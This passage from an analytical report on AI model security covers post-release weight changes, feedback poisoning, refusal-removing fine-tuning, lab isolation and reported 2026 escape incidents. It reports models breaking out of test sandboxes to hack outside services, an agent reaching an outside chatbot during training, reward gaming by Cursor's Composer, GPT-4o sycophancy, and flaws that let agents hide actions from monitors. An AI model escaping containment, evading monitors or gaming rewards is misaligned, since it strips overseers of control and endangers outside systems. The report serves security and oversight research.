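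Sparse training could also make restrictions on network links less effective. This sparse network's 16-bit gradients occupy 400 GB instead of 2 TB, so sending them once over the 4 MB-per-second link in the earlier verification example would take about 28 hours instead of almost six days. That is still far too slow for conventional training. RigL would also have to combine the dense gradients from all the machines whenever it updates the connections. Random growth avoids this step, because machines that share a random seed can choose the same new connections without sending gradients for the missing ones.

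The effect on computing speed is small for now because GPUs skip few of the zeros. Chips designed to skip scattered zeros could change that. US export controls measure a chip's speed on dense matrices, so such a chip could do more useful sparse training than its score would indicate.

Sparse training supports the same-model assumption more directly. A laboratory that prunes a model after testing it has to test it again, because pruning changes the network. With RigL, the final checkpoint already has the connections that the served model will have. Tests on earlier checkpoints are less informative, because RigL may replace many of the connections later in training. If the laboratory quantises the finished network, it still has to test the quantised version.

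A model can perform much worse if it is served with sparse attention but trained without it. Sparse attention keeps all the weights but relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. *MTraining* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a test with very long texts, with both using sparse attention to generate the answers. The version trained with sparse attention scored 68.58%, and the version trained with ordinary attention scored 30.60%. If a laboratory tested the second version with ordinary attention and then switched to sparse attention to save money, it could be serving a much less capable model than the one it tested, with the same weights.

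## Models whose weights change after release

Switching to sparse attention changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Companies also change the weights after release, sometimes several times a day, so a served model can change between announced releases. The table lists four ways the weights can change, in order of how directly serving affects them. Companies have used three of these in products, while the fourth, test-time training, is publicly known only from research.

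| | What changes | Where and how often | Who can influence it | Tests before users see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining (ChatGPT) | The main model | In training, five times in about a year | People who rate answers | Automated tests, expert trials, safety tests and a small trial with users |
| Customer fine-tuning (OpenAI) | One customer's version | In OpenAI's training service, whenever the customer starts a job | That customer | Tests in 13 safety categories |
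| Live reinforcement learning (Cursor) | The main model | In training, as often as every few hours | Anyone who uses the product | Coding tests, in the case of the Composer model |
| Test-time training (research) | Some of the weights, for one document | In the serving chips' memory, every 512 to 1,024 tokens in one design | Whoever wrote the text | None on the changed weights |

### Periodic retraining

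In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its May 2024 launch. Each involved new post-training, but the model kept the same name. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being sycophantic, or too eager to please. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

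The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

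OpenAI reviewed the update before the weights changed, but did not test for this fault. It also did not announce the update in advance and admits that its release notes gave too little detail, so a researcher who had tested GPT-4o in March might not have known that the results were out of date.

Developers who use OpenAI's API can request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in OpenAI's model list. A name without a date may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. Using a dated name makes unannounced changes less likely, but developers can't inspect the weights to confirm that they haven't changed.

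### Poisoned feedback

User ratings also give outsiders a way to influence training deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attacker who can write prompts and rate the model's answers but can't write the answers. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then approves only the false one. The coin flip is needed because a model that always gave the false statement would learn little from the rating.

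In one experiment, the researchers invented an animal called a wag and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. On two-choice questions, the rate at which the model picked the false description rose from 5% to 51%. It rose to 65% when the attack prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?" Guessing would give 50%, so the simpler attack reduced the model's answers to roughly chance but didn't make it reliably pick the false description.

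The attack was weaker on questions without answer choices. At the same dose, the model went back to its original answers about the wag. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open answers contained the false content. Code was easier to influence. After 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote insecure code that turns off the check that a website is genuine in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows is easier than teaching it something new.

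Mixing in ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. When 100 poisoned examples about false financial news were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the trained model chose the false answer in 73% of two-choice questions, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable under DPO, another way of learning from ratings, but the figures they give are only 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones, so the training method may matter more than they suggest. They also tried the coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, a commercial model, and it gave the attacker's chosen answer 43% of the time. But they trained only open models on the poisoned ratings, and a company that trains a commercial model might filter such ratings out.

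### Customer fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads at least ten prompts with good answers and receives a separate model with its own name. Other customers still get the original, so the fixed-weights assumption holds for them. But OpenAI also serves many fine-tuned versions that did not exist when it reviewed the original for release.

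OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and active customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Tessl, a software company, wrote after the May announcement that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Many developers fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the best-known method, which freezes a layer's original weights, W, and adds the product of two narrow grids:

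adapted weights = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. For a layer with d = k = 8,192 and r = 16:

weights in W = 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

weights in B and A = (8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144

The adapter has 1/256 as many weights as the layer. At sixteen bytes per weight, training it takes about 4 MB, compared with about 1.1 GB for the whole layer. The machine must still hold W and the activations, but a server with modest spare memory may be able to fine-tune a model it could not fully train. This is another weakness in the limited-hardware assumption.

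The operator can add the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, W, and save the result as a new model, or leave W alone and calculate the adapter's contribution separately for each request. Separate calculation lets thousands of adapters share one base model, as in *S-LoRA* (2023), but a check that covers only the base weights will miss a malicious adapter.

Training jobs can share machines too. The Decoder reports that Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the company Thinking Machines, runs several adapter training jobs in parallel on the same hardware. Software then has to keep the customers' data apart.

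Red Hat (2026) warns that developers share adapters through public websites and cloud storage without scanning or signing them. Red Hat sells a platform that it says reduces this risk, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. But vLLM's documentation also advises against allowing adapter loading on a running production server unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

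A customer can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. A brief from Stanford HAI (2024), a university research institute, describes experiments in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to override many of the guardrails in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. It cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models then accepted harmful requests unlike those in the training data, such as for bomb-making instructions and malware. These were 2023 models, so the result doesn't show how well current checks work.

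The brief concludes that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer in risk to open models. But closed providers have more control, because they can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and shut it down. Microsoft's Azure cloud service rejects training files if it detects enough harmful content in them, and it tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model if too many of its answers fail in any of 13 categories, which include violence, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. No category is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, though the one for illegal acts could cover both.

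A careful attacker might pass these checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the training data can look harmless and the finished model can seem safe until it receives a trigger known only to the attacker. Providers therefore also need to monitor fine-tuned models while they are in use.

### Live reinforcement learning at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on what its users do. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is:

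0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model gains by making a suggestion only if the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The training method works best with data from the latest version of the model, so Cursor releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions for the next training step. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, when Cursor wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months.

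*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, a Cursor model that edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs coding tests and releases the new version if they show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

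At that pace, a safety evaluation that took two weeks could describe a model 67 versions old by the time it finished. Cursor's account doesn't mention a separate safety review for each version. The fixed-weights assumption fails here, and so does the assumption that a model in training doesn't act on the outside world. Most reinforcement learning uses simulated tasks, but Composer learns from work on customers' real projects, where it can read files and run terminal commands.

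Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid tool command, so Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed these problems by counting invalid commands as failures and changing the reward for edits.

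Cursor argues that real users make such cheating harder to hide, because they notice when the work isn't done. Users may notice missing edits but accept insecure code without seeing the flaw. An attacker could also control several user accounts and accept bad suggestions on purpose. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated an attack on code-generation systems through user feedback. Neither of Cursor's write-ups reports such an attack, and its large training batches might make one harder.

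### Test-time training

In test-time training, the model changes some of its weights while it processes a request. In the basic form that *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes, the model predicts each token in the text in turn, and the software then makes an ordinary training update based on the error. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating the whole model this way once, on a text of 100,000 tokens, takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. Most designs therefore update only a small set of weights, called fast weights.

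*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one grid of existing weights in some of the model's ordinary layers as fast weights. The model processes a chunk of text with the fast weights, updates them, and moves on to the next chunk. At the end of the document, the software restores the original values. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, a 4-billion-weight model scored 78.7% with this method and 74.3% without it. Both versions had received the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens.

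The update takes one multiplication per chunk and needs neither optimizer state nor a backward pass through the whole network. It runs on the serving machine, so a rule that kept the optimizer off serving clusters wouldn't prevent it. A malicious document could change how the model handles the rest of that document, but a prompt can already do this without changing any weights. The greater danger is that the software fails to reset the fast weights or mixes up different users' weights.

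Keeping each user's weight changes separate takes memory. If the 8,192 × 8,192 layer in the adapter example were a fast-weight layer, each conversation would need its own 134 MB copy at 16 bits, and a hundred conversations would need 13.4 GB.

A laboratory can't test every version of the weights that users' documents might produce, so it can only test the update rule on many different documents, including hostile ones. The published experiments so far have used small models. Feng and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion weights, and *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion.

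### Changed prompts and stored memory

An assistant's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy with a new system prompt before it restored the old weights. Many assistants also store notes about a user and add the relevant ones to later prompts. *Select-TTT* (2026) distinguishes these memory systems, which keep information outside the model's weights, from test-time training. OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

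Checking a model's weights won't reveal changes to its prompts or memories, so a company needs separate records of those. These changes are easier to reverse than changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a false note from the model's memory. If the model learned the same falsehood in training, the company has to retrain it or restore an earlier version.

### Screening, signing and rollback

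Filters can remove obvious attacks on user feedback, such as repeated coin-flip prompts, but attackers can reword the prompts. In Hillel and colleagues' tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so limiting the ratings each account can contribute may work better than collecting more ratings. If an attack needed 100 ratings and each account were limited to five, the attacker would need 20 accounts.

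A staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first, limits the damage from faults that those users notice. OpenAI's small trial missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because users liked the model, so a company should not judge a trial by approval alone.

To control which weights reach users, a company can give each checkpoint a version number and a cryptographic fingerprint, then sign both with a secret key. Serving machines can reject any file without a valid signature. The signed record should also cover the number format and any adapter. With test-time training, the company can sign only the starting weights and the update program.

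A signature shows that the company approved a file, but not that the model behaves well. Its reliability also depends on the security of the signing key. A company that releases a model every few months can keep the key offline and have staff approve each use. With a release every five hours, a program would probably have to sign automatically, and an intruder who controlled that program could approve altered weights. A separate signing service could reduce this risk by checking the test results itself. Serving machines should also reject withdrawn versions, because the signatures on those versions remain valid.

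Rollback is harder when training continues during use. OpenAI needed 24 hours to restore GPT-4o, and Cursor could release four more versions of Composer in that time. A company in Cursor's position would have to stop the training loop as well as restore the old weights. It would also have to restore the optimizer state from before the fault and discard any poisoned feedback, or the next version might learn the same behaviour.

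## What isolation the laboratories say they use

A secure signing service is of little use if an intruder can take over the machines around it. Laboratories rarely publish details of how they protect those machines, and most of what they do publish concerns research clusters. They publish promises and descriptions of their own systems, and outsiders have checked very little of either.

### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

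In June 2024 OpenAI described how it secures the supercomputers it uses for research. They run in Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Kubernetes, a common program for assigning containers to machines. OpenAI's main concern was that someone might steal unreleased weights.

OpenAI says its researchers request access to stored weights through an internal service called AccessManager. More than one person has to approve each request, and the access expires after a set time. The storage connects to the research machines over private links instead of the public internet. The network blocks all traffic leaving the protected environment except to approved destinations, which limits where an intruder could send copied weights. Changes to the code that sets up the infrastructure also need approval from several people, so one stolen account should not be enough to rewrite these rules. OpenAI keeps its methods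 for detecting intruders secret.

For some riskier tasks, OpenAI adds software called gVisor. A program in an ordinary container sends its requests straight to the server's operating system, and a flaw in that system can let the program escape the container. gVisor handles most of those requests itself, which leaves the program fewer ways to attack the operating system.

OpenAI's policy was similar two years later. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework calls for encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several approvals for sensitive actions, and running models in sandboxes with restricted outbound traffic. Encryption protects files on disk and in transit, but a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

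These controls are better suited to stopping a thief than to stopping an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. A thief has to move 500 GB to steal a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight. An agent getting an answer from an outside website may need to send only 100 bytes, so a connection too slow for stealing weights can still be fast enough for an agent.

### The July incident and OpenAI's response

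In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately pausing frontier inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

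OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes and for software that processes a model's output, because a malicious output could exploit a flaw in that software. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent account privileges. It designed new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

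The value of a second barrier depends on how many agents try to get past it. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, an agent gets past both once in 10,000 attempts. In a run with 100 million rollouts, like Beam's, if one rollout in a thousand tried to escape, about ten would succeed. Escapes would be much more likely if a single flaw opened both barriers, as a flaw in a shared service might.

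The July incident is strong evidence against waiting until release to monitor a model. OpenAI (2026) says that the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype it never intended to release, so a company that started monitoring at release would never have monitored it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model afterwards. The incident happened while the models were being tested, not trained, so it does not directly contradict the passive-training assumption that a model still in training does not act outside its cluster.

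The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to reduce the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. It also required safeguards during development, but only for models at the next level, Critical. By August 2026, for every model at least as capable as one called Sol, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. It monitored all inference with tools for Astra, a newer model that it thought might have reached the Critical level in cyberattacks.

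The response provides less evidence about the separate-access assumption, which is that a break-in on the training side does not give access to the serving side, or the reverse. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the pause, so OpenAI could shut down part of its research without taking its products offline. That is evidence of separate operations, but an intruder might still be able to cross between them. OpenAI does not specify which shared services it removed or whether any of them also supported serving machines.

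### The September incident and pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Israeli news site ynet, its task was to identify a person from biographical clues, and nobody had asked it to test the security. The incident contradicts the assumption that models are passive during training, though the agent gained only limited access.

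The monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as expected, and there was confusion about whether to end the run. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. OpenAI then added two separate blocks, each of which it says would have prevented the connection, and decided not to resume training that model.

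OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI has since said it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This is faster than before, but it would have saved little time in September, when most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. A more useful change, also described in the report, is that work now stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

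### Training on stored web pages

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which the company published on 23 October, points out that research settings differ from the settings where customers use its models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

The models still have to learn to use websites, so OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages. An agent can search these pages and practise using web applications without affecting a real site. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI has not explained which safeguards would be enough.

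OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists three layers of containment. A sandbox limits what the model's programs can do. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and keeps the work away from the real server. Network and cloud perimeters "cut the entire cluster off from the internet".

That last phrase is stronger than OpenAI's account a month earlier. In October, OpenAI said it could not fully disconnect the infrastructure because running and monitoring experiments requires outside connections (林, 2026, *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* lists metrics, logging and authentication as the reasons for keeping some of these connections. OpenAI may have removed them by November, but more likely the perimeter blocks everything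 except a few approved routes. In that case, an agent that took over a logging service might still find a way out.

Containment loosens as a model moves towards release. OpenAI's November account divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. In later stages the model has more access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product. Customers can use a released model on their own computers through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

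This creates a new difference between testing and use. An agent that has practised only on stored pages may behave differently on a live site, where forms submit real data and pages change in response to its actions. Even if the weights are identical, an offline safety test is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave on the live internet. Cursor avoids this gap by training on customers' live projects, but it accepts the risks that OpenAI is trying to prevent.

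OpenAI also wants a written safety argument before each frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, compares this to practice in other safety-critical industries but calls it "an aspirational north star", so it is not yet a firm rule.

### Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic announced security measures under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The measures include requiring two people to approve access to model weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

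Anthropic tightened its security again from April 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, two years after OpenAI described a similar rule for its research clusters. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some shared services. Verifying identity should make it harder for an intruder to exploit software that trusts every machine on its network, such as the PyTorch features described earlier.

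Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about separation from the serving side. It says its training and evaluation workloads have "typically run in sandboxes isolated from our production systems". "Typically" allows for exceptions, and the statement covers the sandboxes where models act, which leaves open whether staff accounts, weight storage or management software are shared with production.

Those boundaries did not help in three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems from a third party's test environment, where somebody had left internet access on by mistake. A model can run on one company's machines while its commands run on another's, so isolating the machines that hold the weights does not necessarily contain the model's actions. US Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and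 went undetected for about three months.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a sandbox that connects only to the model's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. It asks them to keep the API keys outside the sandbox, where the model cannot read them. It also asks them to have the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

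For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for training. The training classifier needed changes because a model might learn to evade it instead of learning not to escape. For example, if the software discarded every attempt the classifier caught, successful escapes it missed could still earn rewards.

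Anthropic found that models sometimes exploited flaws in websites to get past obstacles, though it described the actual harm as minimal. Ynet reports that Anthropic later ended live internet access in all its internal tests, before OpenAI announced its offline training.

Safeguards that apply when customers use a model don't automatically cover its other uses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on chats in which contractors gave feedback on the model. Customers and contractors could therefore get different answers from the same weights.

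### Anthropic's isolated prototypes

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security goals, which the company can change. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security rules, mostly to measure how much the rules would slow people down. It had not concentrated on physical protection to match those rules. The roadmap says Anthropic plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

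A second prototype checks that answers from Anthropic's production service come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic does not explain its method. One possible approach is to rerun a sample of requests on a trusted machine and compare the probabilities, allowing for small rounding differences between engines. Such a check could detect that an intruder had replaced the weights of a running engine, which would support the fixed-weights assumption. If the reference weights were the ones Anthropic had tested, it would also support the same-model assumption.

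While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic so that machines can detect tokens changed in transit. It says this has already caught one very rare and harmless fault. A signature would not catch a fault that happened before signing, such as an engine choosing the wrong token.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is no well-known public account from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that describes the isolation of research clusters in similar detail. Their safety policies mostly set goals for protection against theft:

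- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, recommends security levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, based on a scale from the research institute RAND.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 promises to limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it from hacking and theft.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 states an intention to stop a motivated attacker without a government's backing from stealing critical information about its models.

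These policies are hard to compare. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds similar themes across companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but stresses that each has its own approach.

A written policy also doesn't show that the isolation works. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Meta has disclosed that its models accessed real organisations during evaluations, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did.

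| Company and date | Research side | Serving side | Between the two | Not publicly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 (description) | Egress only to approved destinations; several approvals for access to weights | Not covered | Not covered | Methods for detecting intruders |
| OpenAI, August 2026 (description) | Stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services, more monitoring | Product work continued during the pause | Controls between internal networks, with no details about serving | Whether any removed service also supported serving |
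| OpenAI, October and November 2026 (description) | No live internet for models in frontier training | Monitoring in most settings, with product controls | Safety review before each stage | How weights reach serving machines |
| Anthropic, August 2026 (description) | Default block on outbound traffic; escape classifiers | Filters on generally released models | Training and test sandboxes "typically" isolated from production | Shared accounts, storage and management software |
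| Anthropic, October 2026 (description and goals) | Prototypes of isolated workflows | Prototype check on weights in production | Isolated inference planned | Redacted parts of the roadmap |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (recommendation) | Security levels tied to capabilities | No specific design | No specific design | Layout of clusters and networks |
| Meta, February 2025 (commitment) | Access for a core team to high-risk models | No specific design | No specific design | Layout of clusters and networks |
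| xAI, August 2025 (stated intention) | Protection against theft by non-state attackers | No specific design | No specific design | How it separates its machines from Anthropic's at the second Colossus site |

### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the most detailed outside review of any of these systems. According to 林, they spent three weeks from 21 July testing the internal monitoring OpenAI had used until that date. They had access to code, settings and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Some monitors started only after an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent that kept working could delay the check.

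The reviewers also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their findings are good evidence about OpenAI's monitoring in July but weak evidence about its current system.

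Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the newer monitoring on a replay of the July incident, and that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the system had to detect. The September incident was a better test because it was unplanned. The alert again came quickly, but the response was slow.

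OpenAI also had its strongest models attack an isolated copy of its research environment. It gave them source code and settings, and some tests began with the model already in control of the host machine. According to Business Standard, the models found flaws in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected to the outside. Ynet adds that they passed messages between isolated tasks through shared hardware, usually with hints from the researchers. These results are more convincing than a company's assurance that its barriers hold, because companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own systems. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws and tightened its network.

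Anthropic said in August that it planned an independent review with METR. OpenAI said that an outside security consultancy had tested its 2024 architecture, but it did not name the firm or give its findings. None of these published results shows whether an intruder could get from a research cluster to a serving cluster, so the assumption that access to the two is separate still depends mostly on the companies' own statements.

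### What isolation costs

The first stage of OpenAI's monitoring examines the model's internal activity at every token, and other models investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies considerably between workloads. At 20%, monitoring Beam's reinforcement-learning run would take the equivalent of about 1,715 more GPUs, or 16% of the number the run used for inference and training together.

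Besides the pauses of two weeks in summer and 11 days in September, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the engineering work. In August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety research given priority. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

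Complete physical separation would be more burdensome. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks disconnecting data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and doubts that the extra security would justify this. His objection is strongest for research, where staff constantly change programs and inspect results. A serving cluster runs a finished model and needs fewer changes, but it has to accept customers' requests, so the company cannot cut it off completely.

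## Security designs that put the boundary around the weights

The laboratories mostly describe separate controls for research machines and serving machines. Some security researchers would instead put the same kind of boundary around every machine that can read the weights, whatever it does with them.

These designs start from a scale of five security levels that RAND (2024) defined after interviewing 32 experts. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The report describes 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

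| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those organisations |

RAND also pointed out that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to the full weights. A company can therefore keep the weights behind an interface that returns the model's answers but makes the weights hard to copy.

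### Weight enclaves

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for the highest level, SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI laboratories and wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years.

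The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join several buildings over encrypted lines, with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line in case one product has a flaw. The SL5 network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the protected models and every system with direct access to their weights.

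Thiergart and colleagues put training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) inside the enclaves. They do not list generating rollouts or quantising weights, but both need direct access to the weights, so the same rule covers them.

| Activity | Place in the design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Weight enclave | The optimizer reads and changes the weights |
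| Rollouts, safety tests and use by employees' systems | Weight enclave | The inference engine reads the weights |
| Quantisation | Weight enclave | The conversion program reads the weights |
| Interpretability research | Weight enclave | Researchers' programs read the weights |
| Running experiments that a model has written | Outer network | Only the text of the program has to leave the enclave |
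| Work with lower-risk models | Outer network | Their weights are not protected |

The boundary therefore protects a model's weights the same way at every stage, whether the model is halfway through training or finished and answering employees' questions.

Inside an enclave, only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run, and nobody can write and run code interactively. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the area. The racks have metal shielding that reduces radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, because a skilled attacker can extract information from the signals that electronics emit.

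The ban on unsigned code keeps programs written by a model off the machines that hold its weights, so a laboratory doing reinforcement learning could not put code sandboxes on its inference nodes the way Yao and He did. Instead, the enclave would send the model's commands as text to a sandbox in the outer network and get the results back as text. A model that escaped from its sandbox would still be inside the SL5 network, but it would have to cross another boundary to reach its weights.

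The draft's protection is weaker against text and data from outside. The draft requires staff to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks, such as poisoned training examples. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers. They also list models that try to copy themselves out as a threat, but this version has no measures specific to misbehaving models.

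### How slow the outgoing link has to be

Each enclave has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Even an intruder who controls every computer inside, and whom nobody has noticed, can't copy the weights over the network faster than this limit allows. The time to steal a model is its size divided by the speed of the link. A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 GB, or 4 × 10¹² bits:

at 1 Mbit/s: 4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 4 million seconds, or about 46 days

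at 20 Gbit/s: 4 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 10¹⁰) = 200 seconds

The draft leaves each company to choose a number that suits the size of its models. The table shows the trade-off, assuming 4 bytes of text per token.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 500 GB | Tokens that can leave per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kbit/s | 463 days | 3,125 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days | 31,250 |
| 32 Mbit/s | 35 hours | 1 million |
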